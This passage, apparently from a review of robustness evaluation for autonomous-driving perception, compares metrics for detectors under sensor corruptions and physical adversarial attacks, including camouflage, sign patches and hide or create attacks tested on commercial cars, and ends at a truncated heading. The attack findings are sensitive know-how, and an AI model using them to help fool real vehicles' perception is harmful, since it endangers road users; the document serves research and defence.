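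"Cross Sensor", which removes 8, 16 or 20 of the LiDAR's 32 beams, was among the most damaging corruptions, both on its own and combined with missing cameras or frames. Missing cameras, missing frames and incomplete LiDAR echoes each did little harm alone, but incomplete echoes did much more when combined with missing cameras or frames.

Because mRS and mRRS average over severities, they also hide how suddenly a detector fails. In fog, the scores stayed stable at visibilities of 300 and 150 metres but dropped sharply at 50 metres. A car could use such a threshold to decide when to slow down or hand over to the driver.

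### Robustness ratios under attack

Researchers also measure the effect of attacks by dividing a detector's score under attack by its score on clean data. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) tested three white-box attacks on SECOND, a LiDAR detector, using five minutes of simulated driving. Its mAP ratio is the robustness ratio calculated from mAP.

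| Change to the LiDAR data | mAP ratio |
|---|---|
| Points moved by up to 10 cm | 73.20% |
| 300 points added | 78.46% |
| 1% of points removed | 91.77% |

The ratio falls from 98.77% when points can move by up to 1 cm to 89.07% when they can move by up to 5 cm. The results include no control with random movements of the same size. They also omit the clean mAP, so readers can't work out how accurate the detector was before or after an attack.

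In one example from Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, removing 1% of the points makes the detector miss an object completely, although this seems the mildest attack. They also report that the attacks cause both missed objects and false detections. The ratio combines these two kinds of error.

Camouflage on a vehicle can do far more damage. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a white-box attack covers a simulated car with a pattern that lowers the vehicle AP of BEVFormer's base version from 0.618 to 0.191, or 31% of its original value. That 31% can't be compared directly with the 60.4% of NDS that the same detector keeps in RoboBEV, because half of NDS comes from the five errors.

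Five earlier camouflage patterns, designed against 2D detectors, left the score between 0.559 and 0.593, so unusual paint alone doesn't explain the drop. The tiny version of BEVFormer kept 74% of its score, but the team had made the camouflage for the base version, so this was only a transfer attack.

Lyu and colleagues then stuck a printed version of the camouflage on a real car and measured an attack success rate instead. Of the cars that the detector's base version detected in ordinary paint, it missed 49.6% when they had the camouflage. A detection had to reach an IoU of 0.5, so the rate counts cars with badly placed boxes as missed, and the camouflage often caused such boxes in the simulation.

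### Three failures with the same ratio

A single ratio can't show whether an attack hides objects, creates them or shifts their boxes. Suppose a detector finds all ten cars in a scene, places every box exactly and reports nothing else, so its mAP is 1. The table shows three ways to halve that score, calculated with the interpolated AP from the first section and nuScenes's distance limits.

| Failure | AP at 0.5 and 1 m | AP at 2 and 4 m | mAP ratio |
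|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars disappear | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten phantom cars appear, ranked above all the real ones | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All ten boxes move by 1.5 m | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

NDS distinguishes only the last case, in which the boxes move. If the five errors were zero before the attack, NDS falls from 1 to 0.75 when cars disappear or phantoms appear. When the boxes move, it falls further, to 0.65, because the position error of 1.5 metres reaches its cap. A reader can't identify the cause from an NDS of 0.65 alone, but can from the separate position error.

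Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, compare detections on clean and corrupted versions of the same scene in more detail. They measure how much the confidence of matching detections changes, how far their boxes shift, and how many detections have no match, which includes both lost and new ones. They combine the three measures into one number to decide the order of training data. A robustness test that published lost detections, new detections and box shifts separately would show which kind of failure caused a low ratio.

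## Commercial traffic-sign recognition: from missed frames to missed signs

Most of the scores so far describe a detector's output for single frames or images. A production car combines the output from many frames before it shows the driver a sign, so the detector can miss a stop sign in half the frames while the car still displays it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published hide attacks on cars that people can buy, and found that the scores for whole cars differed greatly from the scores for single frames.

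### Thirty combinations and two successes

The team borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they call the tested cars C1 to C4 and list five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), one of which they did not test. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed-limit signs, and C2 recognises both, making five car-sign pairs.

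They chose three hide attacks that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests. These were the attacks of Eykholt and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 attack called FTE, whose developers had also reported success on one commercial car. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them. In the original set-ups, the rebuilt attacks succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of frames, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. The team made two versions of each attack, one on YOLO v5 and one on Faster R-CNN, and tried to transfer them to the cars. With five pairs, this made 30 combinations.

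For each combination, they drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h), starting about 50 metres away, on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which for a stop sign is before the car passes it. Speed limits were judged at the moment of passing because all three cars that recognise them display a new limit only then.

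| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Successful combinations on cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The cars displayed every unaltered sign in every run, so ordinary failures don't explain them. But no control used blank stickers, so covering part of the sign may have contributed. One of the two successes came from the attack with the worst transfer rate between academic models, in the version made on Faster R-CNN. The attack with the best transfer rate never worked on a car.

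The 28 failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because an attack that works 30% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about a third of tests. The low speed also gave the cars about six times as long to detect the sign as they would have in town traffic, since covering 50 metres takes 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because they added up the sales of all five brands, including the one they did not test, and assumed that every car of a brand recognises signs in the same way.

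### Signs that the car remembers

One possible reason for the low success rate is a feature that the team calls spatial memorisation. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past.

To test for this, the team parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 retained the sign in every run, even after a minute, while C1 never did. Ordinary tracking software, which follows objects from frame to frame, typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it.

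This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to create one. A hide attack has to prevent every detection that could put the sign into memory, while a create attack needs only one such detection. Suppose both attacks fail throughout the first half of an approach and succeed throughout the second half. Both have a frame-level success rate of 50%, but on the car the create attack always succeeds and the hide attack always fails, because the car has already stored the real sign.

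Memory can't be the whole explanation for the failed attacks. C1 has no such memory, yet all six attacks on it failed, and the only car they fooled does have it. The scoring rule may account for some of this, since an attack could count as failed if C1 displayed the stop sign at any time before passing it. A simpler explanation is that the attacks transferred poorly to the manufacturers' networks. Wang and colleagues say only that memory might be a major factor.

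### Fifty frames, one detection

Suppose a car has 50 frames in which to detect a sign and stores the sign after a single detection. If the frames are independent, a hide attack that works in 95% of them has a 7.7% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of keeping a real sign from being stored. A create attack that works in only 5% of frames has a 92.3% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting a fake sign stored.

Real frames are not independent, which makes the hide attack more likely to succeed and the create attack less likely. The number of frames the car needs before it stores a sign matters even more, as the last row of the table shows.

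| Assumption | Hide, 95% per frame | Create, 5% per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Independent frames, one detection is enough | 7.7% | 92.3% |
| Outcome can change only every ten frames, one detection is enough | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Same outcome in all 50 frames | 95% | 5% |
| Independent frames, three detections in a row needed | 99.4% | 0.6% |

Requiring three detections in a row reverses the result. The rule makes the car ignore brief phantoms, but a few isolated detections are no longer enough for it to register a hidden sign. The asymmetry therefore depends on how quickly a car stores what it detects, which manufacturers don't disclose. The memory test shows only that one second is enough for three of the four cars to store a sign.

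### System-level scores for hiding and creating

Wang and colleagues turn this idea into two scores that researchers can calculate from frame-level tests of any detector. The approach starts at distance d, where the detector can first find the unaltered sign. The researcher divides it into n equal stretches and measures the share of frames in which the attack succeeds in each stretch, f₁ to fₙ. The car drives at speed v and needs time t to store a sign, so the approach contains m memory segments:

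m = d / (v × t)

SysHA = Π (fᵢ)^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

SysHA is the estimated success rate of a hide attack on the whole system, and SysAA is that of a create ("appearing") attack. With a storage time of one second, an approach of 30 metres at 10 metres per second has three segments. If a hide attack works in 90%, 90% and 20% of the frames in these segments, its average success rate is 67%, but SysHA is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 16%. For a create attack with the same success rates, SysAA is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 99%.

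When the frame-level rates are equal, SysAA can never be lower than SysHA, because succeeding in every segment is one of the ways to succeed in at least one. With five segments and a frame-level rate of 50%, SysHA is 3.1% and SysAA is 96.9%, a difference of 93.8 points. The frame-level rate therefore overstates the success of hiding and understates that of creating, each by 46.9 points. For hiding, the error is larger at a frame-level rate of 67%, where SysHA is only 13%.

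Both formulas use the share of frames in which an attack succeeds as the probability that it succeeds over a whole segment, which is a rough approximation. At 20 frames per second, a one-second segment contains 20 frames. If a hide attack works in 95% of them, the formula gives it a 95% chance of succeeding over the segment. If the frames were independent, the true chance would be 36% if a single detection were enough for the car to recognize the sign, and almost 100% if the car needed to detect the sign in most of the frames.

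The team then applied SysHA to the three hide attacks, this time as white-box attacks on academic detectors. They tested printed stop signs outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres.

| Attack | Lowest rate in any 5-metre stretch | Average over frames | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 10.0% | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 56.6% | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 3.1% | 47.5% | 5.2% |

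FTE works in 88.9% of frames within the last 5 metres but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres, where the car would almost certainly store the sign. Across six other detectors, the attacks' average success rate was 39.1% when counted by frame but 12.6% when measured by SysHA. The SysHA figure is closer to the 6.67% measured on cars, but this only weakly supports the formula because the cars also had different networks and drove much more slowly.

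Because the storage time is unknown, the published SysHA is an average over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. But SysHA depends heavily on the storage time. For the attack of Zhao and colleagues at 30 mph, the formula gives about 70% if the car needs one second to store a sign, 17% if it needs 0.2 seconds and 0.1% if it needs 0.05 seconds. The average of 45.1% therefore can't be taken as the success rate against any particular car.

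The system-level scores also reverse the ranking of hide and create attacks. In the white-box test, the hide attack of Zhao and colleagues worked in about three times as many frames as their create attack. At system level, creating succeeds 87.6% of the time and hiding 45.1%. For transfer attacks, the figures are 64.2% and 12.4%. Frame-level improvements to a create attack can also add little at system level. Combining one pattern for long distances with another for short ones raised a create attack's frame-level rate from below 70% to above 80%, but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

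*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a test of create attacks, which Wang and colleagues did not try on their four cars. The test covered two commercial systems, with ten drives past the sign in each scenario. A false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of drives. After each drive, the team moved the car away from the site to clear the sign from the system's memory, since otherwise one success could have carried over into the next run. The result fits the prediction that creating is easier than hiding, but it doesn't show how much easier, because the attack and the test conditions differ from those in the hide tests.

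Because the system has memory, a defence against hiding has to restore the sign only long enough for the car to store it, while a defence against creation has to work throughout the approach. A mislabelling attack that works only at long range could succeed if later detections don't replace the stored class.

### Missed stops, hard braking and lost trackers

Three studies measure success by driving or tracking failures, which are closer to what the car does than the sign shown on its dashboard.

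*AdROD* (Wu, Guo et al., 2026) counts how often a car fails to stop at a stop sign with an adversarial patch. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang et al., 2026) counts how often a camouflaged vehicle makes a self-driving car brake hard. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang et al., 2024) counts how often tracking software loses an object and how often that loss leads to a collision or a needless emergency stop.

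| Study | What counts as a failure | What is real | What is simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | the car stops on or beyond the line, or never brakes for the sign | nothing in the stopping test | street, camera images, patch and car |
| Ju and colleagues | braking of at least 3.0 m/s² within three frames | street images from nuScenes | camouflage and the car's reaction |
| Ma and colleagues, tracking | the object's box no longer fits any existing tracker | patch, vehicle and video in the physical test | nothing in the physical test |
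| Ma and colleagues, driving | a collision or needless emergency stop | tracking errors modelled on the physical test | street, vehicles and driving |

AdROD is a defence that checks images with several randomly varied versions of a detector. AdROD-I checks every frame, while AdROD-II checks only after a tracked object has suddenly vanished for three frames. In the simulated test, the car begins to stop once it has detected the sign in at least three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. A "safe stop" ends before the line, a "marginal stop" ends on it or slightly past it, and a "missed stop" means the car never confirmed the sign.

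Without an attack, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch, the undefended detector got worse quickly as speed increased. Even when the team partly matched the patch's brightness to its surroundings, which weakens the attack, the detector missed more than half the stops at 40 km/h. AdROD-I missed none at any speed, and AdROD-II missed stops only rarely, at 40 km/h.

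Wu and colleagues also slowed the perception software from 20 updates per second to as few as 5. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers 20 metres in 1.8 seconds, which allows 36 updates at 20 per second but only 9 at 5 per second. At lower rates, AdROD-II missed more stops because it had too few frames to detect that the sign had vanished. The undefended detector's results depended mainly on the car's speed rather than the update rate.

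In a separate outdoor test, a printed patch had no effect on the undefended detector at 20 to 12 metres, hid the sign in every frame at 8 to 4 metres, and hid it in 46% of frames closer than that. A car with spatial memory would have stored the sign before the patch began to work, so the distance at which a patch works matters as well as its average success rate. The missed stops in the simulator must come from runs where the patch hid the sign for almost the whole approach, because three suitable detections would have been enough to start braking.

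The camouflage of Ju and colleagues makes a vehicle's predicted box drift sideways, rather than hiding the vehicle or creating a false one. The drift occurs as the two vehicles move relative to each other and the viewing angle changes, so the camouflaged vehicle appears to be cutting in. On average, the box moved 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres over three frames. In tests on scenes not used to design the camouflage, this caused hard braking in 55.3% of cases with one set of tracking, prediction and planning software and 62.2% with another.

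This attack would hardly change a detector-level score such as mAP, even while the planner braked for a vehicle that was staying in its lane, because a box that is half a metre off still counts as correct under three of nuScenes's four distance limits. The highest published success rate, 87.5%, is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from only eight scenes, the same ones the team used to design the camouflage. The main results also don't include the rate of hard braking without camouflage. The attack transferred poorly to a detector it wasn't made for, moving the box by at most 0.13 metres in the last frame.

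Ma and colleagues attack the tracker, the software's running record of an object's position and speed. A tracking program usually creates a tracker only after the detector finds an object in several consecutive frames, and deletes it only after several misses. Their patch makes the detector report the object slightly to one side, so the tracker records a false velocity and drifts away from the object. When the attack ends, the detector finds the object again, but the new box is too far from the tracker for the program to match them.

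The attack took an average of 2.8 frames and succeeded in 98.1% of digital tests across four detectors and four tracking programs. It also succeeded in 77.5% of 40 videos of a real car with a printed patch. By contrast, Ma and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an attack on detection alone has to succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to have a significant effect. Fooling the detector in three frames out of 60 would give a frame-level success rate of only 5%, but it may be enough to make the software lose track of a car.

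For the driving test, the team modelled the tracker's false position on the physical results and fed it into Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, running in a simulator, instead of showing the patch to a simulated camera. A tracker that drifted into the lane caused a needless emergency stop in 91.3% of runs, and one that drifted out of the lane caused a collision in 71.3%. These rates apply only once the tracker has drifted, so they aren't the chance that a printed patch causes a crash. The paper's text gives a 65.0% collision rate at 40 km/h, but its table lists 65.0% as the average at 20 km/h and 77.5% as the average at 40 km/h.

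Spatial memory would help little in such cases. A sign stays where the car first saw it, but a pedestrian or another vehicle can move, so the software has to keep updating that object's position instead of storing it for a minute.

### The case for testing the detector alone

Tests on whole cars are slow. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car for three runs with each of 14 signs. They estimate that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the sunlight would change enough to affect the attacks. A detector test doesn't require closing a road and can replay the same images thousands of times on any number of detectors.

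Detector tests also let engineers find out why a sign was missed. Nobody outside the company can tell why C2 missed the altered stop signs. The network may be vulnerable, or the manufacturer may have set a high confidence threshold to avoid false alarms, and each cause needs a different fix. An engineer with access to the detector's boxes and scores could tell which it was. Wang and colleagues therefore say that frame-level scores are still useful, and SysHA and SysAA can't be calculated without them.

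The average over all frames is misleading. If a study published the outcome of every frame in order, with the distance to the object, readers could apply a one-detection memory, AdROD's three-frame rule or a tracker's deletion rule to the same recording. They could then estimate how an attack would affect different cars without driving each one past the sign.

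## Comparing scores across detectors, corruptions and attacks

The table below lists the rules of the main evaluation in each of the last seven sections.

| Evaluation | Outcome | Unit | Match rule | Denominator | Confidence threshold | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAP | sign missed or mislabelled | sign | box with the right class | signs detected without a patch | set for each detector to balance precision and recall | same signs without a patch |
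| PASR | person with no box at all | image | any overlap | images with a person detected when clean | the detector's own | detector's output on clean images |
| AdvRoad | false object at the poster | poster position in a frame | centres less than 2 m apart | all attempts | 0.1 | bare road, random pattern, vehicle photo |
| Winter and colleagues | any error | ranked boxes in each class | IoU of 0.5 | clean mAP | none | clean mAP |
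| Robust Detection Benchmark | any error | ranked boxes in each class | IoU of 0.5, or 0.5 to 0.95 | clean score (for rPC) | none | clean score |
| RoboBEV | any error, including position and size | ranked boxes in each class | centres within 0.5 to 4 m | clean NDS (mRR) or DETR3D's error (mCE) | none | clean NDS or DETR3D |
| Commercial cars | sign not displayed in time | combination of attack version, car and sign | sign on the dashboard | 30 combinations | unknown | unaltered signs |

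All seven evaluations compare results on altered input with some reference, usually the same detector on unaltered input. Only the test of commercial cars scores a whole approach to a sign, while the other six score images or frames. Four report a share of attempts, and three report one score relative to another. In REAP, a result of 40% means that the detector loses 40 of every 100 signs it had detected. Under PASR, it means that 40 of 100 images contain a person with no box, and in AdvRoad, that a false object appears at 40 of 100 poster positions. A 40% fall in mAP doesn't correspond to any particular number of lost objects. Researchers need the boxes and confidences, not only the percentage, to score results again under another rule.

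The names of metrics also make scores harder to compare. Nguyen and colleagues list a "fooling ratio", the share of images attacked successfully. One study counts an attack as successful only if it removes every box in the image. Nguyen and colleagues also list an "image-level blind degree", which they define as the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object above a threshold, so a higher value means the detector is blinded in fewer images.

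### Confidence thresholds

An attack that lowers every confidence by 0.2 without changing their order leaves AP unchanged, as the fog did in the scene of four cars. But its success rate at a confidence threshold of 0.5 depends on how confident the detector was before the attack. If detector A gives its correct boxes a confidence of 0.9, they fall to 0.7 and all stay above the threshold, so the attack success rate is 0%. The rate is 100% for detector B, which gives its correct boxes 0.6 and loses all of them when they fall to 0.4.

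This doesn't make B the weaker detector. Suppose A's false boxes have a confidence of 0.6 on clean images and B's have 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, A reports all its false boxes and B reports none, so A's safety margin comes with false alarms. If an engineer instead sets the thresholds just above the false boxes, at 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, both detectors have perfect precision and recall on clean images, and neither loses an object under the attack.

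Real detectors don't separate correct and false boxes this neatly, so a researcher usually has to match either their precision or their recall. At 90% precision on clean images, one detector might find 80% of pedestrians and another only 60%. Lowering the second detector's threshold until it also finds 80% might reduce its precision to 70%.

For hide attacks, it seems fairer to compare detectors at equal precision on clean images, because a low threshold makes objects harder to hide but causes more false alarms. Equal recall on clean images is fairer for create attacks, since a detector with a high threshold can suppress phantoms by reporting very little. REAP balances precision and recall for each detector, which removes much of the difference in confidence scales, although the detectors may still end up with different precision and recall. The threshold should always come from separate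 clean images, because choosing it on attacked images would tune the detector to the attack. A shared threshold makes sense mainly when the car's software applies the same cut-off to any detector.

### Corruptions that test the same weakness

An average over 15 corruptions looks like 15 separate tests, but a detector that copes with one kind of noise probably copes with others. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured this effect on image classifiers. For each pair of corruptions, c₁ and c₂, they compared three copies of a network. They trained m₀ on clean images only, m₁ on a mixture of clean images and images with c₁, and m₂ on a mixture of clean images and images with c₂. R(m, c) is the accuracy of network m under corruption c divided by its clean accuracy. The overlapping score is:

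O(c₁, c₂) = max{0, ½ × (a + b)}

a = [R(m₁, c₂) − R(m₀, c₂)] / [R(m₂, c₂) − R(m₀, c₂)]

b = [R(m₂, c₁) − R(m₀, c₁)] / [R(m₁, c₁) − R(m₀, c₁)]

The term a is the gain on c₂ from training on c₁, divided by the gain on c₂ from training on c₂ itself, and b is the same ratio with c₁ and c₂ swapped. Suppose a network keeps 50% of its accuracy under either of two noises. Training on the same noise raises this to 90%, and training on the other noise raises it to 80%. Both terms are then 0.3 / 0.4, so the overlap is 0.75. A score of 1 means that training on one corruption helps as much as training on the other, and 0 means that training on one doesn't help with the other.

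Laugros and colleagues calculated the overlapping score for all pairs of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, which the Robust Detection Benchmark also uses. The three types of noise overlapped strongly with one another, and corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlapped significantly. The results were very similar for two network architectures.

The team then tested whether methods that improve benchmark results help equally on all corruptions. The table lists corruption errors for ResNet-50 relative to AlexNet, so lower is better. The first group contains the three noises, four blurs and pixelation, and the second contains the other seven corruptions. "Border" paints over the edges of the image, and "obstruction" covers a random square.

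| Training method | First group | Second group | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Ordinary and stylised images | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

ANT lowers the error by 21 points in the first group but only 5 in the second, where AugMix does better. The first group contains eight of the 15 corruptions, so an ordinary average favours methods like ANT. Border and obstruction don't overlap with any of the 15, and three of the four methods make the network worse at handling them. A good benchmark score may therefore be a poor guide to how well a network copes with a leaf stuck to the camera lens.

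These overlaps come from classifiers and may differ for detectors. The score also averages two directions, so it can't distinguish two corruptions that moderately help each other from two where only one helps the other. Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with any already there. That would make the benchmark more varied, but not more typical of traffic. A carmaker might reasonably keep both motion blur and defocus blur if its cameras often suffer from both.

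*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts corruptions by cause and visible effect instead. The causes are the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing, and data transfer. Combining these with effects such as noise, blur or occlusion gives 12 groups. The 15 test corruptions fall into eight of the groups. One group contains four blurs, another contains three types of noise, a third contains three weather effects, and the other five contain one corruption each. None of the 15 represents colour errors, occlusion, transfer faults or faults that develop over several frames.

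Averaging within each group before averaging across groups can change a ranking. Suppose one detector scores 20 on the seven noises and blurs and 10 on the other eight corruptions, while another scores 10 on the first set and 17 on the second. The first detector has the higher plain average, 14.7 against 13.7, but the second has the higher average over groups, 15.3 against 12.5. Pixelation and JPEG compression still overlap with noise and blur, even though they have their own groups.

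### Equal severity levels, unequal damage

Severity 3 fog and severity 3 noise may not damage an image equally, because the programmer chose the fog's density and the noise's strength separately, without a common measure. Becker and colleagues therefore measured how much each level changes COCO images. Their measures include LPIPS and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the average squared change in pixel values in decibels. More damage means a higher LPIPS but a lower PSNR.

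| Severity | Fog, PSNR | Gaussian noise, PSNR | Fog, LPIPS | Gaussian noise, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 dB | 22.3 dB | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 12.3 dB | 15.8 dB | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 11.8 dB | 10.6 dB | 0.40 | 0.66 |

At severity 3, fog is stronger than noise by PSNR but weaker by LPIPS. From severity 1 to 5, PSNR falls by only 2.2 dB for fog, compared with 11.7 dB for noise. If a detector's score falls more slowly in fog as severity rises, that may be because the fog hardly gets thicker rather than because the detector handles it better.

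Structural similarity (SSIM), the third measure, also ranks fog as much stronger than noise at severity 3. But the SSIM values need checking, because two versions of Gaussian blur at severity 5 have very different SSIM losses (0.032 and 0.393) despite similar PSNR (20.8 and 21.3 dB) and LPIPS (0.54 and 0.49). The study may have calculated SSIM differently for the two sets of corruptions.

Corruptions with the same name and severity level can also damage an image by different amounts. At severity 3, the ImageNet-C version of Gaussian blur has an LPIPS of 0.40, while a version from research on perceived image quality has 0.16, about the same as the ImageNet-C version at severity 1. A higher level doesn't always mean more damage either. "Elastic transform", which warps the image, has an LPIPS of 0.51 at level 2 and 0.21 at level 3. It also moves objects but leaves their ground-truth boxes in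 place, so a detector can lose points for correctly locating an object that has moved.

Five of the 24 distortions from image-quality research have the maximum recorded PSNR of 50 dB at every level, which suggests that they left the images practically unchanged. Including them in an average would raise every detector's robustness ratio.

Becker and colleagues present these measurements only to describe the images, not to predict how hard a corruption is for a detector. For driving, physical units would be more useful where they exist. A score at 50 metres' visibility, as in the fog tests of MSC-Bench, is easier to relate to road conditions than a score at severity 3.

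### How many independent tests

An attack that succeeds in 60 of 100 frames has a measured success rate of 60%, but the underlying rate could be higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for a measured share p of n independent trials:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With 60 successes in 100 independent frames, the interval runs from about 50% to 69%.

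Video frames are rarely independent. Suppose the 100 frames come from five clips of 20 frames each. The within-clip correlation ρ is 0 if two frames from the same clip are no more alike in outcome than frames from different clips, and 1 if the outcome never changes within a clip. For clips of m frames, the effective sample size is approximately:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.47, the effective sample size is 100 / 9.93, or about 10. The success rate is still 60%, but its interval runs from about 31% to 83%. Recording 200 frames per clip instead of 20 would barely help, because with the same correlation the effective sample size would rise only from 10.1 to 10.6. Adding clips would help much more. Five clips are too few to estimate ρ reliably, so even the wider interval is only a rough guide.

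The same formula gives wide intervals for small tests. In the test of commercial cars, attacks succeeded in two of 30 combinations, which gives an interval of about 2% to 21%. This is probably still too narrow, because both successes involved the same car and sign. The FTE attack failed in all ten of its combinations, but that result is compatible with an underlying success rate of up to 28%.

What counts as an independent sample depends on the claim. Thousands of images of one printed patch can give a precise success rate for that patch, but they count as only one trial of the method that produced it. Comparing two methods therefore requires several patches from each.

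When two detectors process the same images, computing a separate confidence interval for each can obscure a real difference. Suppose an attack hides an object from one detector in 60 of 100 independent scenes and from the other in 50. Their intervals, about 50% to 69% and 40% to 60%, overlap. But if the detectors disagree in only 12 scenes, and the first detector alone fails in 11 of them, chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. If they disagree in 50 scenes, split 30 to 20, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time. Distinguishing these cases requires both detectors' results for each scene.

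### PADetBench: the same scene for every attack

Nobody can film two patches outdoors under exactly the same light and from exactly the same position. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using the CARLA simulator. It combines three objects, ten kinds of weather, two vertical camera angles, eight horizontal directions, five distances and three locations to produce 7,200 images. For each attack, it renders the same images again and changes only the surface of the vehicle or person. The main tests cover 20 physical attacks and 48 detectors, with clean surfaces and random noise patterns as controls.

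When the scene is fixed, a difference between two attacks' results can't come from a cloud or a slightly different camera angle, but the simulated results may not hold on real roads. The paper supports the realism of its images with a quiz in which readers try to pick out the simulated pictures, though all of them are simulated. Comparing detections in matching real and simulated scenes would be a better test.

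PADetBench defines attack success rate (ASR) as 1 minus a robustness ratio, which is the attacked score divided by the clean score. Its ASR therefore measures the relative drop in score, not the share of attempts that succeed, and it can be negative because some patterns make people easier to detect. The AdvTshirt patch has a median ASR of 3% across the 48 detectors in PADetBench, but an ASR of 36.5% on Faster R-CNN in the tests by Cao and colleagues. These figures do not contradict each other, because the two studies used different images, detectors and definitions of ASR.

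Lian and colleagues prefer recall to AP because a hide attack is meant to make the detector miss objects. The choice of metric greatly affects the results for ACTIVE, an attack that covers a vehicle with camouflage. The table gives each score for clean vehicles, then for camouflaged ones.

| Detector | Recall | Share of recall lost | AP | Share of AP lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQ | 98.3% → 97.2% | 1% | 80.9% → 45.7% | 44% |
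| YOLOv6 | 98.5% → 96.8% | 2% | 90.7% → 74.7% | 18% |
| EfficientNet | 97.7% → 91.2% | 7% | 88.1% → 50.6% | 43% |
| DINO | 97.5% → 88.3% | 9% | 78.0% → 23.6% | 70% |
| CentripetalNet | 94.3% → 75.3% | 20% | 78.0% → 55.8% | 28% |
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6% → 26.8% | 68% | 77.2% → 14.1% | 82% |

EfficientNet looks more robust than CentripetalNet by recall but less robust by AP. Lian and colleagues single out DDQ as robust among transformer-based detectors, but it loses 44% of its AP. The broader finding that newer YOLO models resist ACTIVE well holds under both measures, since YOLOv5 to YOLOv8 lose at most 8% of their recall and 19% of their AP.

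Low-confidence boxes probably explain much of the gap. Lian and colleagues describe the "50" in their scores as a confidence threshold of 0.5, but in detection benchmarks it normally means an IoU of 0.5. If it means IoU here, recall counts any box that fits the object well enough, even if its confidence is too low for a car to act on. Recall is a suitable measure for hide attacks only when it is calculated at a stated confidence threshold.

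Viewpoint can also reverse a ranking. Under the ACTIVE attack, YOLOv6 has a higher recall than FreeAnchor in the main test (96.8% against 85.5%). In a separate test of 100 images at varying vertical camera angles, YOLOv6 falls to 73% while FreeAnchor detects every vehicle. In another 100 images from viewpoints across a hemisphere, YOLOv6 leads again, with 97% against 79%. The main test includes only two vertical angles, so it could easily miss a weakness at others. But neighbouring angles produce similar images, so the 100 images provide much less evidence than 100 independent tests would.

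Lian and colleagues say that attacks look stronger in the original papers partly because those papers tested them in easier conditions. Without bad weather, darkness and distant views, ACTIVE reduced the score of a detector called PVT to 51%. Results from the full benchmark support this explanation if PVT is measured by recall, which is 82.7% under ACTIVE, but not if it is measured by AP, which is 35.5%.

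The random patterns show how much of the damage comes from an unusual surface alone. On Faster R-CNN, they lower recall from 84.6% to 47.9%, well over half the drop that ACTIVE causes. On the transformer-based DAB-DETR, they lower recall slightly more than ACTIVE does, to 90.9% compared with 92.8%. The published ASR doesn't subtract the effect of the random patterns.

With 48 detectors, researchers could also calculate what Nguyen and colleagues call effective robustness. They would fit a trend that predicts the attacked score from the clean score, then subtract the prediction from each detector's actual attacked score. A positive value means the detector resists the attack better than others with similar clean accuracy. Unlike a plain ratio, this measure doesn't tend to reward a poor clean score, but it depends on which detectors are used to fit the trend.

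### What a report should state

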